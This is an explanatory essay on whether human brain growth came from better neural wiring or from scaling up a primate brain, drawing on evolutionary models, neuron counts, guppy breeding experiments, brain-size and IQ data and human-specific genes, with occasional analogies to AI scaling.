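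1. The body can spend energy on any organ. If a little more energy would do more for reproduction in the immune system than in the brain, selection shifts energy from the brain to the immune system. This continues until an extra calorie is worth about the same in both.
2. Suppose a mutation improves the brain's wiring, so that it can do the same thinking with 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%.
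3. If extra thinking is worth little, or if extra neurons add little thinking, the brain should shrink and the body should spend the savings elsewhere.
4. Hominid brains grew instead.
5. Therefore extra thinking was valuable, extra brain tissue supplied it, and some improvements in wiring made it worthwhile to have more brain tissue.

Yudkowsky compares this to the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently increases total spending on it. If lamps become more efficient, people may light so many more rooms that they spend more on lighting than before. But people whose rooms are already bright enough will just spend less. Likewise, if hunters could already outwit every deer, better brain wiring would lead them to evolve smaller brains.

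A simple model shows when each outcome occurs. Suppose that the amount of thinking equals the brain's efficiency times its size, and that the cost of the brain is proportional to its size. Selection settles on the size at which a little more brain would cost as much as it brings in. These three ways in which thinking might pay off are invented for illustration:

| Benefit from thinking | If efficiency doubles | If the cost of brain tissue halves |
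|---|---|---|
| Doubles when thinking quadruples | Brain doubles | Brain quadruples |
| Rises by the same amount with each doubling of thinking | No change | Brain doubles |
| Approaches a ceiling, with each doubling of thinking halving the gap | Brain shrinks by 29% | Brain grows by 41% |

Better wiring enlarges the brain only in the first case, where the value of extra thinking falls slowly. Reducing the resources each unit of brain tissue needs enlarges it in all three, and doubling the benefit from thinking has the same effect as halving those resources. Growth is therefore more reliable evidence of lower resource needs or greater benefits from thinking than of better wiring. In the second case, the brain would triple in size if each unit of tissue needed two thirds less, even with no change in wiring.

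Even if Yudkowsky is right that enlarging an *Australopithecus* brain would not have been enough to make a human, brains could have grown because the disadvantages of a larger brain diminished. The fifth step of his argument holds only if nothing else changed the advantages and disadvantages of a larger brain.

He is cautious about how far the argument goes, and it gives no estimate of how quickly returns fall as brains get bigger. He also infers that selection for larger brains has not been strong very recently, because some people have larger heads than average without endangering their mothers at birth, and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than we do. He suggests that the benefits of more thinking, or of more brain tissue, have levelled off.

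### Cheaper brains and better uses for them

Better food is the most obvious alternative explanation. Tools, meat and cooking could have given hominids more energy for each hour of effort, allowing them to support larger brains. The same changes could also have made intelligence more useful, if cleverer individuals were better at taking advantage of them.

*Human brain evolution in a Malthusian economy* (Chu, 2024) turns this into an economic model. Each family's number of children depends on how much food it produces beyond what it needs to live. A larger brain increases both the food produced and the food needed, so average brain size rises when the extra food produced exceeds the extra food needed. A new tool or the use of fire can start this rise without any change in how brains work, provided that larger-brained families gain more from it. As the population grows, each person has less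 land, and the benefit of a larger brain falls. The model shows that this explanation is consistent, but it assumes that larger brains make people better at getting food.

The timing fits only partly. Tattersall and colleagues date the first stone tools to more than 2.6 million years ago, but brains in Gingerich's series did not start growing until about 2.0 million years ago. The first period of growth overlaps with the appearance of handaxes, between 1.78 and 1.6 million years ago. According to *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025), researchers think control of fire arose or became established in the Middle Pleistocene, which began about 770,000 years ago. Cooking could therefore have contributed to the second period of growth, but it explains the first only if people were using fire much earlier. The causation could also run the other way, with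 larger brains making it possible to control fire.

Birth may also have limited brain size. A large head makes childbirth difficult, and Yudkowsky thinks this could explain why nobody is born with a head three times the normal size, even if such a person would be superintelligent. A change in the pelvis, or more brain growth after birth, would have loosened this limit without making the brain better at thinking.

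Chimpanzee brains reach adult size between the ages of two and five, while brain scans suggest that human brains keep growing until about twelve. McElreath (2018) points out in *Sizing up human brain evolution* that giving priority to the brain delays the growth of the body, so children stay small, vulnerable and unproductive for longer. A long childhood therefore explains larger brains only if someone else can feed the children. Some researchers argue that early *Homo* mothers had help from other members of the group, in which case several adults would have supplied the energy for each child's brain.

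Tattersall and colleagues note that brains grew independently in at least three lines: *Homo erectus* in Asia, Neanderthals in Europe and the ancestors of *Homo sapiens* in Africa. The same improvement in wiring is unlikely to have arisen three times by chance. More likely, all three lines had better tools or food, or had inherited an earlier improvement in wiring that made further growth worthwhile. An inherited improvement would still support Yudkowsky.

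### Growth without better wiring

In *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, González-Forero and Gardner (2018) built a model to test competing explanations for the evolution of human brain size. In the model, females use their skills to obtain energy, and their genes determine how much of that energy goes to growing the brain, the reproductive tissue and the rest of the body at each age. Learning and remembering skills takes energy and brain tissue.

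In this model, brains reached human size when 60% of the challenges involved individuals working alone against the environment, for example to find food. Another 30% involved cooperating with a partner, and 10% involved competition between groups. More cooperation led to smaller brains, because individuals could rely on their partners' skills. Competition between individuals started an arms race in brain size, but human-sized brains used too much energy for the race to stabilize at that size. For brains to reach human size, learning also had to keep benefiting individuals who were already skilled, which might happen if accumulated culture gave them more to learn.

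These changes took brains from *Australopithecus* size to modern human size in a model that includes no improvement in wiring. The model is therefore a counterexample to the claim that brain growth requires better wiring, though it doesn't show that wiring stayed the same in real hominids. Better wiring might even be what kept learning worthwhile for skilled individuals.

The researchers found the 60% figure by searching for the mix of challenges that best reproduced known brain and body sizes, so it is not an independent measurement either. When González-Forero and Gómez-Robles compared a later version of the model with the fossils, it got the final sizes of six *Homo* species about right but many of the growth paths wrong. In the model, Neanderthals reached their full brain size much too early, and the brain of *Homo habilis* swung between 400 and almost 1,000 grams.

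That later version, which González-Forero published in 2024, tracks evolution over time. In it, the brain grows as a by-product. The only trait under direct selection is the number of mature ovarian follicles, the structures that release eggs. Brain size increases because genes that enlarge the brain also tend to increase the number of follicles later in life.

In the model, survival is the same for everyone and fertility depends only on follicles, so direct selection can act only on follicles. A larger brain still helps an individual acquire skills, which bring in energy that supports reproduction. When González-Forero counts these indirect effects, larger brains mostly increase reproductive success early in the expansion and slightly reduce it near the end.

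For most of the growth, larger brains were still a net benefit, as Yudkowsky's argument requires. But the end of the growth is a problem for his first step, in which selection keeps adjusting each organ until an extra calorie is worth the same in every organ. In the model, slightly smaller brains would have been better, but they did not evolve because genes could not change brain size without also changing other traits.

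## What a doubled brain buys

If a brain can reach human size without better wiring, size might explain most of what humans can do that apes cannot. Large gains in intelligence would then seem easy, since adding more of the same tissue takes much less design than reorganizing it. Researchers have tested the link between brain size and ability by comparing species, breeding fish for larger brains, and scanning the brains of people who have taken IQ tests.

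### A scaled-up primate brain

The best argument that brain size matters comes from neuron counts. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counts neurons by dissolving brain tissue into a liquid in which only the cell nuclei survive. Each cell has one nucleus, so counting the nuclei in small samples gives the total number of cells, and a marker shows which nuclei belong to neurons. *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) uses these counts to show that brains are built differently in different groups of mammals.

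Having ten times as many neurons makes a rodent brain about 35 times as heavy, because the neurons also get larger, but makes a primate brain only ten or eleven times as heavy. In a later review, *The Remarkable, Yet Not Extraordinary, Human Brain*, Herculano-Houzel (2013) calculates that a rodent brain the weight of ours would have about 12 billion neurons. Ours has about 86 billion, as the primate scaling rule predicts for a brain of its size. The same rule predicts about 28 billion for chimpanzees. She calls the human brain a scaled-up primate brain and suggests that our abilities may come simply from having so many neurons.

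Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the future of AI, drew on this work in a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. In his account, human ancestors put more resources into the same kind of brain. Our brains are more than three times as large as a chimpanzee's, and we have a longer childhood in which to train them, which he compares to training a larger AI model for longer. He argues that other species did not do the same partly because too few of their young would survive a long childhood. If a small animal has a 50% chance of dying in any three months and its childhood lasts 30 months, only about one in a thousand will live to use what it learned. Our ancestors were large and long-lived, and had companions to learn from, so a big brain and a long childhood could benefit them.

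The neuron counts are less certain than they sound. The average of 86 billion comes from the brains of four men, and Goriely (2024) calculates in *Eighty-six billion and counting* that with so few brains, the true average could be anywhere from 73 to 99 billion. Another group used the same method on five elderly women and found an average of 67 billion. The women's brains were lighter than the men's, which might explain part of the difference, but the two lightest of the five had the most neurons.

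The chimpanzee figure is predicted from brain size, so the threefold ratio mostly restates the difference in volume. Such predictions can also be far off. In Nautilus' *The paradox of the elephant brain*, Herculano-Houzel recalls expecting an African elephant to have perhaps 3 billion neurons in the cerebral cortex and 21 billion in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports a count of about 6 billion in the cortex and 251 billion in the cerebellum.

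An elephant has three times as many neurons as a human, so the total number can't be what makes humans cleverer. The number in the cortex matches intelligence better. Humans have 16 billion cortical neurons, gorillas and orangutans 9 billion, and chimpanzees 6 to 7 billion, according to Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region*. But gorillas have considerably more cortical neurons than chimpanzees, even though chimpanzees use tools far more in the wild.

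### Test scores across species

In *Do some taxa have better domain general cognition than others*, psychologist Robert Deaner and colleagues (2006) pooled published experiments to look for general ability in primates. They sorted the experiments into nine types, such as finding a way through a maze or working out which of several crossed strings leads to food, and compared 24 genera, or groups of closely related species. According to Discover's *What are the smartest primates*, few genera did well on one type of task and badly on another, with the great apes clustered at the top and lemurs at the bottom.

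In 2007 the team tested which of eight measures of brain size best predicted these results. The size of the whole brain and the size of the neocortex, its folded outer layer, both predicted them well, but measures that corrected for body size did not. This favours the size hypothesis, because total tissue is the closest thing a brain has to an amount of computing power. But in Grand Valley State University's *Bigger Is Smarter!*, Deaner says that some correction for body size is probably necessary. Men have larger brains than women on average, yet there is no consistent difference in IQ, and elephants and whales have larger brains than either.

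*The comparative science of "self-control"* describes two tests that MacLean and colleagues (2014) gave to 567 animals from 36 species, mostly mammals. In the first, an animal repeatedly found food in one place, then watched the experimenter move it, and had to search in the new place instead of the usual one. In the second, the animal learned to reach into the open end of an opaque tube for food. The experimenter then swapped in a transparent tube, and the animal had to keep using the open end instead of grabbing at the food through the wall. Again, absolute brain volume predicted success better than brain volume corrected for body size.

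Both tests measure whether an animal can hold back an unhelpful movement, which is a small part of intelligence. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* found that these birds do about as well at this as great apes, though their brains are a small fraction of the size. *Self-control has a social role in primates* (Dunbar and Shultz, 2025) reanalysed the data from MacLean and colleagues and found a significant link between scores and brain size in monkeys and apes, but not in other mammals. It also examined five tasks that other researchers had used to test self-control. The scores fell into two groups, so the tasks probably don't all measure the same ability.

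The link is strongest among primates. In 1999, Michael Beran and colleagues tested how well 116 animals from 12 primate genera adapted when the rewarded choice changed. *The ten-million-year explosion* (Peñaherrera-Aguirre, Sarraf and colleagues, 2023) reports that the scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with skull capacity, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation with body size was 0.87, so the experiment gives no particular reason to attribute the scores to brain size rather than body size. Beran's team still used skull capacity to estimate scores for extinct hominids. Their formula adds five points for every 100 cm³, which gives about 13 for a chimpanzee, about 59 for a living human, and slightly more for Neanderthals.

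These comparisons rank species but don't show how much ability a given amount of brain tissue adds. Species with larger brains also differ in their hands, eyes, lifespans and wiring, and any of these could affect the scores.

### Guppies bred for larger brains

A breeding experiment avoids much of this problem, because the animals come from the same stock and the breeder chooses which trait to change. Alexander Kotrschal, a biologist then at Uppsala University, and his colleagues bred guppies from three populations, selecting one line in each for large brains relative to body size and another for small ones. After two generations, relative brain size differed by 9% between the two kinds of line, according to *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish*.

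The team then taught females that food would appear beside a card with a particular number of symbols, either two or four. To test them, the researchers put up the cards without food and recorded which side each fish swam to first. They changed the size of the symbols between training and testing so that a fish could not succeed by remembering size instead of number. *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues, 2013) reports that the large-brained females did better. If brain size made no difference, chance would produce a gap this big in about six experiments out of a thousand.

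The biologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe doubted that the difference was in learning. Small-brained fish might have eaten less during training and so had fewer chances to learn, or large-brained fish might have preferred four symbols from the start. Kotrschal and colleagues replied that the fish had no other food and that all ate every day. Untrained fish from the same populations also showed no significant preference for either number.

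Kotrschal's team answered another objection less convincingly. Healy and Rowe suggested that large-brained fish might notice the symbols more easily because they have a larger visual region. The team replied that each region takes up the same share of the brain in both lines. But the same share of a larger brain is a larger region, so better vision could explain part of the result.

Later tests gave mixed results. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014), in *A larger brain confers a benefit*, found that large-brained males were faster to learn the way through a maze to a female. By the fifth generation, the lines differed by 15.4% in relative brain size and 11.9% in number of neurons. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* tested 96 females from the seventh generation on a task in which the rewarded choice kept switching, and found that brain size did not predict how they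 learned.

The larger brains also had drawbacks, since the large-brained guppies developed smaller guts and produced fewer offspring. The anthropologist Leslie Aiello, who helped develop the idea that brains and guts compete for energy, told National Geographic that she was wary of applying the result to other species and wanted to see the experiment repeated in mammals (*Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*).

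The guppies are the best evidence that enlarging a brain can improve learning with little time for evolution to redesign it, but they don't show what doubling a brain would do. Going by the first learning result, a 9% difference in brain size probably mattered. Doubling would take another seven or eight increases of that size, and there is no reason to assume that the benefit would keep growing at the same rate.

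### Brain size and IQ

People with larger brains tend to score slightly higher on IQ tests. In the interview, Shulman puts the correlation at 0.25 to 0.3, based on large brain-scan studies that set out their methods in advance. Yudkowsky gives about 0.3. On this scale, 0 means no relationship and 1 means brain size predicts IQ perfectly. At a correlation of 0.3, brain size accounts for only 9% of the variation in IQ, so people with brains of the same size still differ greatly in IQ.

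Shulman uses these figures to estimate the effect of doubling a brain:

1. The standard deviation of brain size is about 10% of the average. If each standard deviation multiplies brain size by 1.1, doubling it takes 7.3 of them, because 1.1 to the power of 7.3 is about 2. (Shulman says eight.)
2. Someone whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average has, on average, an IQ higher by the correlation times one standard deviation.
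3. One standard deviation of IQ is 15 points, so the predicted gain is 7.3 × the correlation × 15.

| Correlation | Variation in IQ accounted for | Predicted gain from doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% | 22 points |
| 0.25 | 6% | 27 points |
| 0.3 | 9% | 33 points |

A gain of 27 points would take an average person into the top 4% of the population. That is a big improvement for one person, but much smaller than the difference between a chimpanzee and a human.

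Shulman offers the estimate to explain why brains didn't keep growing. Doubling the brain would raise its energy use from 20% to about 40% of what the whole body uses now. A hunter-gatherer who used that extra energy to fight infection or survive famine might well have left more children. On his account, doubling the brain would have brought a moderate cognitive return, but the fitness return may have been negative.

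The calculation is only an illustration, partly because it assumes that larger brains cause the higher scores. Yudkowsky points out that good nutrition or resistance to parasites in childhood could improve both brain size and scores. Comparing siblings removes influences that a whole family shares, and in large samples the sibling with the larger brain still tends to score slightly higher. But if half the correlation came from things like nutrition that affect both, the predicted gain would fall to 11–16 points.

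The estimate also goes far beyond the data. Nearly everyone's brain is within three standard deviations of the average size, or between about 25% smaller and 33% larger, and nobody knows whether the trend continues to 100% larger. The predicted gain depends on whether standard deviations multiply or add. If each one adds a fixed 10% of the average, a doubling takes ten of them and the gain is 30 to 45 points. Yudkowsky concludes only that a 25% increase in brain size does not automatically produce superintelligence, since some people have brains that much larger than average.

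IQ ranks people against one another. A score of 130 means that someone did better than about 98% of people, not that they can solve 30% more problems than someone who scored 100. The scale has no meaning for a mind that outperforms everyone, and researchers have no agreed way to give a chimpanzee a score. So even if the prediction of 27 points were reliable, we would not know how much problem-solving ability the tissue added.

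The estimate could also be too low. Errors in measuring IQ weaken the correlation. The five women's brains also suggest that brain size is only a loose guide to the number of neurons. If intelligence depends on the number of neurons, doubling that number might raise intelligence more than the trend in brain size predicts.

### Faults in a shared design

The differences among people have led to another argument about AI. The brains of the least and most intelligent people are almost identical, so the changes needed to get from one to the other must be small. An AI that reached the bottom of the human range should therefore pass the top very soon afterwards.

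Katja Grace of AI Impacts rejects this reasoning in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015). She asks us to imagine a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, although some do hundreds of miles an hour and others barely move. A slow one may just have a broken fuel tank, which could take an afternoon to fix because the design work is already done. Someone who builds a car from scratch and gets it to two miles an hour can't infer that it will soon match the fastest rocket cars. Getting from the first crude car to a rocket car could take two centuries.

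The same could be true of people. Every generation acquires new harmful mutations, and selection removes them only gradually. If these mutations cause much of the variation in intelligence, the size of the human range depends on how fast they appear and how fast selection removes them. The range would then tell us little about how hard it is to design a better brain. The one exception Grace allows is if the harm done by a typical mutation happened to match the difficulty of designing a small improvement.

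She argues that harmful mutations could plausibly account for a lot of the variation, and that as long as this is so, the narrowness of the physical differences is weak evidence about AI. She does not claim to know that mutations are the main cause.

Her argument also affects the doubling calculation. Some mutations might both stunt the brain and damage its wiring. Brain size would then correlate with IQ because small brains are more often faulty, and adding tissue to a healthy brain might do nothing. The guppy experiments suggest that brain size also has some effect of its own, but the same problem may affect them, since breeding for small brains could have made harmful mutations more common in those lines.

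### Whether size could be the whole difference

Yudkowsky argues that size is not the whole explanation, partly because selection can change the size of an organ quickly, and the guppies support that part of his argument. The two lines differed by 15.4% after five generations, so each changed by about 1.4% per generation. At that rate, a brain would double in size in about 50 generations.

However, the breeders decided which guppies reproduced, so brains could keep growing even though large-brained fish had fewer offspring. In the wild, having fewer offspring could have stopped that growth. Herculano-Houzel estimates that a billion neurons use 6 kilocalories a day, whatever their size. By her figures, going from a chimpanzee's 28 billion neurons to a human's 86 billion would take almost 350 extra kilocalories a day, which an ape would have trouble finding. Human brains may therefore have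 grown slowly because the extra energy was hard to get, and not because better wiring had to evolve first.

The IQ figures give Yudkowsky's view better support. A chimpanzee's brain is about 12.5 standard deviations smaller than a living human's. If the human correlation between brain size and IQ, 0.2 to 0.3, held that far down, it would predict an IQ between 44 and 63. Most people who score in that range learn to talk, but chimpanzees do not, even when people raise them. This calculation is as rough as the doubling one and has the same weaknesses, but if the human trend is even roughly right, size accounts for only part of the gap, and the rest must come from wiring, a longer childhood or what people learn from one another.

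Size and wiring may also have increased each other's value. Yudkowsky compares this to an innovation that costs $1 million and makes everything a company does 1% better, which would be a terrible purchase for a company worth $10 million but an excellent one for a company worth $1 billion. Similarly, a change in wiring might do little for a small brain but a great deal for a large one, and better wiring could make further growth worthwhile. If so, there is no single correct way to divide the credit between size and wiring, because the contribution of each depends on the other.

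The human line got from an ape's abilities to ours with three or four times as much brain tissue, not a hundred times as much, together with whatever else changed in the brain and in how our ancestors lived. Yudkowsky uses this case against the claim that every modest gain in intelligence requires a huge increase in computing power.

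## Copied genes and repeated cortical units

A genome carries instructions for growing brain cells, not a description of each cell. An embryo follows many of those instructions repeatedly, so a small change to one of them can add a lot of tissue. Evolution could also reuse parts that already worked. If the human brain evolved mostly in these ways, a large gain in ability may have needed little new design.

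Copying could mean three different things here, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. A genome can gain an extra copy of a gene, an embryo can develop more copies of a circuit, or the brain can gain a second version of a whole area, which then takes on a new function.

### How an embryo enlarges its cortex

The neocortex is a thin sheet of neurons that all form deeper in the embryo's brain, from founder cells lining its fluid-filled cavities. The neurons travel outward along the fibres of long cells called radial glia, and those that take the same route end up stacked in a column. Rakic (2009), in *Evolution of the neocortex*, calls this account the radial unit hypothesis.

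It divides growth into two stages. At first each founder cell divides into two founder cells, so their number doubles with every round. Later each division produces one neuron and one cell that can divide again. If F founder cells go through k rounds of doubling, and each of the resulting cells then produces n neurons:

- columns = F × 2^k
- neurons = F × 2^k × n

One more round of doubling therefore doubles the whole cortex, while one more division in the later stage adds only one neuron to each column, or 1% if a column has 100 neurons. *Brain Development, VI* states that the length of the first stage sets the area of the cortex and the length of the second sets its thickness. Consistent with this, a human cortex has about 1,000 times the area of a mouse's but is only about twice as thick.

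Enlarging the cortex by a factor of x takes log₂ x extra rounds.

| Comparison | Size of the larger cortex | Extra rounds of doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Human and chimpanzee | 3 times | 1.6 |
| Human and macaque | 10 times | 3.3 |
| Macaque and mouse | 100 times | 6.6 |
| Human and mouse | 1,000 times | 10.0 |

The chimpanzee figure comes from *Human-specific gene makes mice smarter*, a news release from MPI-CBG, a Max Planck Institute in Dresden. The calculation assumes that all of the increase was in area. Rakic writes that fewer than seven extra rounds could account for the difference between mouse and human, but seven rounds give only a 128-fold increase, which is about right for the difference between mouse and macaque.

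By this arithmetic, an ape's cortex would reach human size if every founder cell divided once more and then half of the resulting cells divided again. An embryo could do this by staying in the first stage a little longer. *Progenitor diversity during formation of the mammalian neocortex*, a review from May 2026, confirms that the length of this stage differs between mammals and reports that researchers think it correlates with brain size.

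Geneticists have enlarged the cortex of mice by changing single genes. When they removed a gene that embryos need to kill surplus cells, more founder cells survived. The mice grew a larger cortex, and their normally smooth cortex began to fold. A change that kept more founder cells dividing had an even greater effect. Many of the extra neurons still settled into a sheet of fairly normal thickness, so the embryo's existing developmental processes could arrange them.

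But these mice could not survive, and Rakic thinks it unlikely that the same mutations contributed to evolution. A larger cortex also requires changes elsewhere. Folding makes neurons' routes to the surface longer and more curved, so the radial glia have to last longer. In human fetuses, a stream of neurons migrates into the thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex. Rakic suggests that this stream supplies the extra thalamic cells a larger cortex requires. Researchers had not seen it in rodents, carnivores or monkeys. Rakic does not mention chimpanzees, so the stream could be older than the human line.

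The doubling rule is also too simple. *Mathematical Modeling of Cortical Neurogenesis* (Picco, García-Moreno and colleagues, 2018) showed that neurons can increase without a proportional increase in founder cells, because the number of neurons also depends on the length of the later stage and the mix of dividing cells. Suppose a founder cell divides ten times, and each division produces one cell that becomes a neuron. If those ten cells each divided once more before becoming neurons, the same founder would produce twenty neurons, so evolution could have doubled the neurons without adding any founder cells.

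### Whether the cortex repeats one circuit

More columns would be more useful if every column could do the same general job. In the 1950s the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle found that vertically stacked neurons in a cat's cortex tend to respond to the same kind of touch on the same patch of skin. He later proposed that the whole neocortex repeats one basic circuit, and that an area handles vision or touch mainly because of the signals it receives. A repeated circuit would need fewer genetic instructions, and the genome has far too little room to specify every connection. *Evolution of the human brain* still treats columns as building blocks and attributes the growth of the primate cortex mainly to an increase in their number.

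According to Rakic, researchers have abandoned the idea that cortical columns are all alike, because their make-up varies between areas of one brain and between species. Anatomists have described more than 50 distinct areas in the human cortex. The primary visual area has an unusually large layer for incoming signals, and primates have a type of inhibitory neuron, the double bouquet cell, that rodents lack. Areas differ partly because of their inputs, but also because genes are active in different patterns among the founder cells before signals from the senses arrive. Experience refines the connections later.

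Cortical columns in all mammals share a loose common plan, in which excitatory and inhibitory neurons are connected vertically in a regular way. A new column therefore starts with a working layout, though selection may have to adjust it for the column's task.

### Three genes found only in humans

Gene duplication is a copying error that leaves a genome with an extra copy of a gene. UCSC Genomics Institute's *A New Genetic Clue to How Humans Got Such Big Brains* explains that this helps evolution because the original gene keeps doing its job while the copy is free to change. Of roughly 100 genes that duplicated in the human lineage, only about ten have copies that are active, present in every human genome examined and free of common mutations that would cut the protein short. Three of these are the main candidates for a role in the brain.

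The gene **ARHGAP11B** began about five million years ago as an incomplete copy of *ARHGAP11A*. According to *Transcriptional Regulators and Human-Specific/Primate-Specific Genes in Neocortical Neurogenesis*, a change to one DNA base later altered how cells read the copy and gave its protein a new ending. *The Gliocentric Brain* attributes the gene's effect on brain growth to this single-base change and notes that Neanderthals and Denisovans, two extinct groups of humans, also had the gene.

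The gene causes basal progenitors to multiply before they produce neurons. These cells descend from the founder cells and make their neurons a short distance further out. *Human-specific gene ARHGAP11B promotes basal progenitor amplification and neocortex expansion* (2015) identified the gene among 56 that are especially active in human radial glia and have no counterpart in mice.

*Human-Specific Genes, Cortical Progenitor Cells, and Microcephaly* reports that when researchers briefly switched the gene on in mouse embryos, basal progenitors became more common and, in half of the cases, the cortex folded. *Human-specific ARHGAP11B induces hallmarks of neocortical expansion in developing ferret neocortex* (Kalebic, Gilardi and colleagues, 2018) reports that ferret embryos given the gene produced neurons for longer and put more of them in the upper layers of the cortex. Marmoset fetuses were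 a more realistic test because they carried the gene with its own human control switch, which kept its activity near the natural level. They too developed a larger and more folded cortex.

The closest comparison with apes comes from organoids, small clumps of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells. *Human‐specific ARHGAP11B ensures human‐like basal progenitor levels in hominid cerebral organoids* reports that adding the gene to chimpanzee organoids doubled their basal progenitors, while blocking its protein in human organoids reduced them to the chimpanzee level. This is strong evidence that the gene affects the supply of dividing cells, but it does not show how much larger a chimpanzee's fully developed brain would be with the gene, because the extra cells might each produce fewer neurons.

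The only evidence of how the gene affects behaviour comes from mice. A permanently altered line had about 50% more dividing basal progenitors as embryos and a larger cortex as adults, though the cortex did not fold. In one test, the researchers kept moving the only water bottle to a different corner of the cage, and the altered mice made fewer mistakes than ordinary mice in finding it. Wieland Huttner, who led the work, told MPI-CBG that this most likely indicates better cognitive abilities. According to the Mouse Genome Informatics database, however, the same mice did no better than ordinary mice at learning the way to an escape hole or remembering where they had received a shock. They were also less anxious, which could have affected how they explored the cage.

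This gene does not enlarge the cortex the way the doubling rule describes. The mice had no more dividing cells than usual in the layer where founder cells sit, and the extra neurons they had as adults were in the upper layers. Their cortex became thicker as well as wider.

**NOTCH2NL** took longer to become useful. Chimpanzees and gorillas have an inactive partial copy of its parent gene, *NOTCH2*, but orangutans do not, so the copying probably happened after the orangutan line split off about 14 million years ago. UCSC Genomics Institute's *State of Science* dates the change that switched it on in our ancestors to three or four million years ago. Humans now have three active versions. *Evolution of Human Brain Size-Associated NOTCH2NL Genes Proceeds toward Reduced Protein Levels* found that later evolutionary changes reduced how much protein they make.

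The *NOTCH2NL* genes strengthen a signal that tells radial glia to keep renewing themselves and delay turning into neurons. This delay can increase the final number of neurons because it leaves more cells to make them. *Evolving Roles of Notch Signaling in Cortical Development* describes experiments in which extra *NOTCH2NL* prolonged renewal in mouse embryos and human organoids, and removing it made cells mature early and reduced the output of neurons. People who are missing part of the chromosome where these genes lie can have unusually small heads, and people with an extra copy of it can have large ones. However, the missing or repeated stretch runs between two of the *NOTCH2NL* genes, so other genes within it may contribute. Embryos and organoids can't be tested for learning, so these experiments don't show how the extra neurons affect behaviour.

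**SRGAP2C** changes how neurons connect. It arose two to three million years ago, before most of the growth in brain size. Its shortened protein attaches to the protein from the original gene, *SRGAP2A*, and causes cells to break down the latter. With less of the original protein, connections between neurons mature more slowly and become more numerous.

Schmidt, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *A human-specific modifier of cortical connectivity and circuit function*, gave the gene to mice and used a modified rabies virus to trace which cells sent signals to particular neurons. These neurons received more connections from other parts of the cortex, both near and far, but no more from regions below the cortex. They also responded more reliably when something touched the animal's whiskers.

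The mice then had to tell two rough textures apart with their whiskers and lick on the correct side for a reward. After 50 sessions, 60% of ordinary mice and about 90% of altered mice had reached 75% accuracy. Chance would produce a difference this large about 4% of the time, but the difference appeared in both groups the team trained separately. The altered mice also learned faster in an earlier stage of training, when the reward alternated between left and right and a mouse could succeed by remembering the previous trial. This suggests that they were not just better at feeling the textures. But the textures were present in that stage too, so Schmidt and colleagues could not fully separate better touch from better learning.

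In monkeys, the same gene slowed the growth of the insulation around nerve fibres in part of the prefrontal cortex and altered connections between regions, according to *Brain developmental and cortical connectivity changes in transgenic monkeys*. This insulation develops later in humans than in chimpanzees, which may leave more time for experience to shape the wiring.

### Thousands of smaller changes

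Besides duplicated genes, changes in when and where shared genes are active may account for much of what distinguishes humans from chimpanzees. Geneticists look for such changes among *human-accelerated regions*, stretches of DNA that hardly changed in other animals but changed quickly on the human line. About 3,000 are known, with an average length of 260 bases, according to *An ancient enhancer rapidly evolving in the human lineage promotes neural development* (2025). About 96% lie outside the parts of genes that encode proteins, and almost half may be enhancers, which increase the activity of other genes.

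In an earlier experiment, the human version of the enhancer HARE5 made progenitor cells in mice multiply more and enlarged the animals' cortex. The 2025 study links a different enhancer to cognitive flexibility, the ability to adapt when a rule changes. That enhancer is ancient, so we can't tell from its usefulness alone how much its recent human changes added.

Work from 2026 connects more of these regions to brain growth. *3D epigenome of glial cell types in developing human cortex* found that human-accelerated regions overlapped 1.35% of the stretches of DNA that were more accessible in outer radial glia, a type of basal progenitor, and 0.56% of those more accessible in radial glia next to the brain's cavities. *Intraspecific sequence variation and complete genomes* tested eight other fast-changing human sequences in embryonic mouse brains and found that several were active enhancers.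 UC Davis' *Finding Human Brain Genes in Duplicated DNA* describes two more candidate duplicated genes, which researchers found using a more complete human genome.

*Human-specific morphoregulatory signatures in basal radial glia characterise neocortex evolution*, published in October 2026, identified several hundred stretches of DNA that differ between species and may regulate genes in these progenitors. Many probably have effects too small for present experiments to detect. The few famous genes may therefore mislead us about how many changes it took to make a human brain. Selection could have made a large number of small changes, because it can shift many variants at the same time.

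### What evolution copied

The evidence for copied genes is good, but none of the three was a ready-made improvement. *ARHGAP11B* needed a further mutation, *NOTCH2NL* was inactive for millions of years, and *SRGAP2C* is useful because it partly disables its parent gene. Copying errors happen easily, but most produced nothing useful, and selection had to find the few that a lucky change had made useful.

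There is also good evidence that larger brains contain more copies of roughly the same circuit, with some differences in cell types and connections. The human neuron count is consistent with this, since it is close to what the primate scaling rule predicts.

The idea that evolution copied a cortical area and gave the copy a new function is much more speculative. Researchers produced a second, mirror-image map of the whiskers in the mouse cortex by raising the level of a growth signal called Fgf8 in embryos. Rakic notes that similar mirror-image copies of sensory areas have arisen in evolution, so a small genetic change could have produced one quickly. He also points out that mice have no recognizable counterpart to the main human language areas. But the mouse and human lineages separated 90 to 100 million years ago, and these experiments don't show that a new area appeared after our split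 from chimpanzees or that a duplicate ever took over language.

### A few adjustments or many improvements

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, thinks evolution adjusted little beyond the size of the brain and the length of its training. In his view, the brain consists mostly of a few general-purpose learning circuits that evolved long before humans did, and experience fits them to particular tasks. He sees the human brain as a standard primate brain made larger, with a longer childhood and some tweaks for language. He compares this to the GPT series of language models, whose developers got much of the improvement by scaling up a similar design.

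Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, attributes the difference between humans and chimpanzees to "a whole bag of design improvements", each of which made the next one possible. He suggests that this series never began in chimpanzees.

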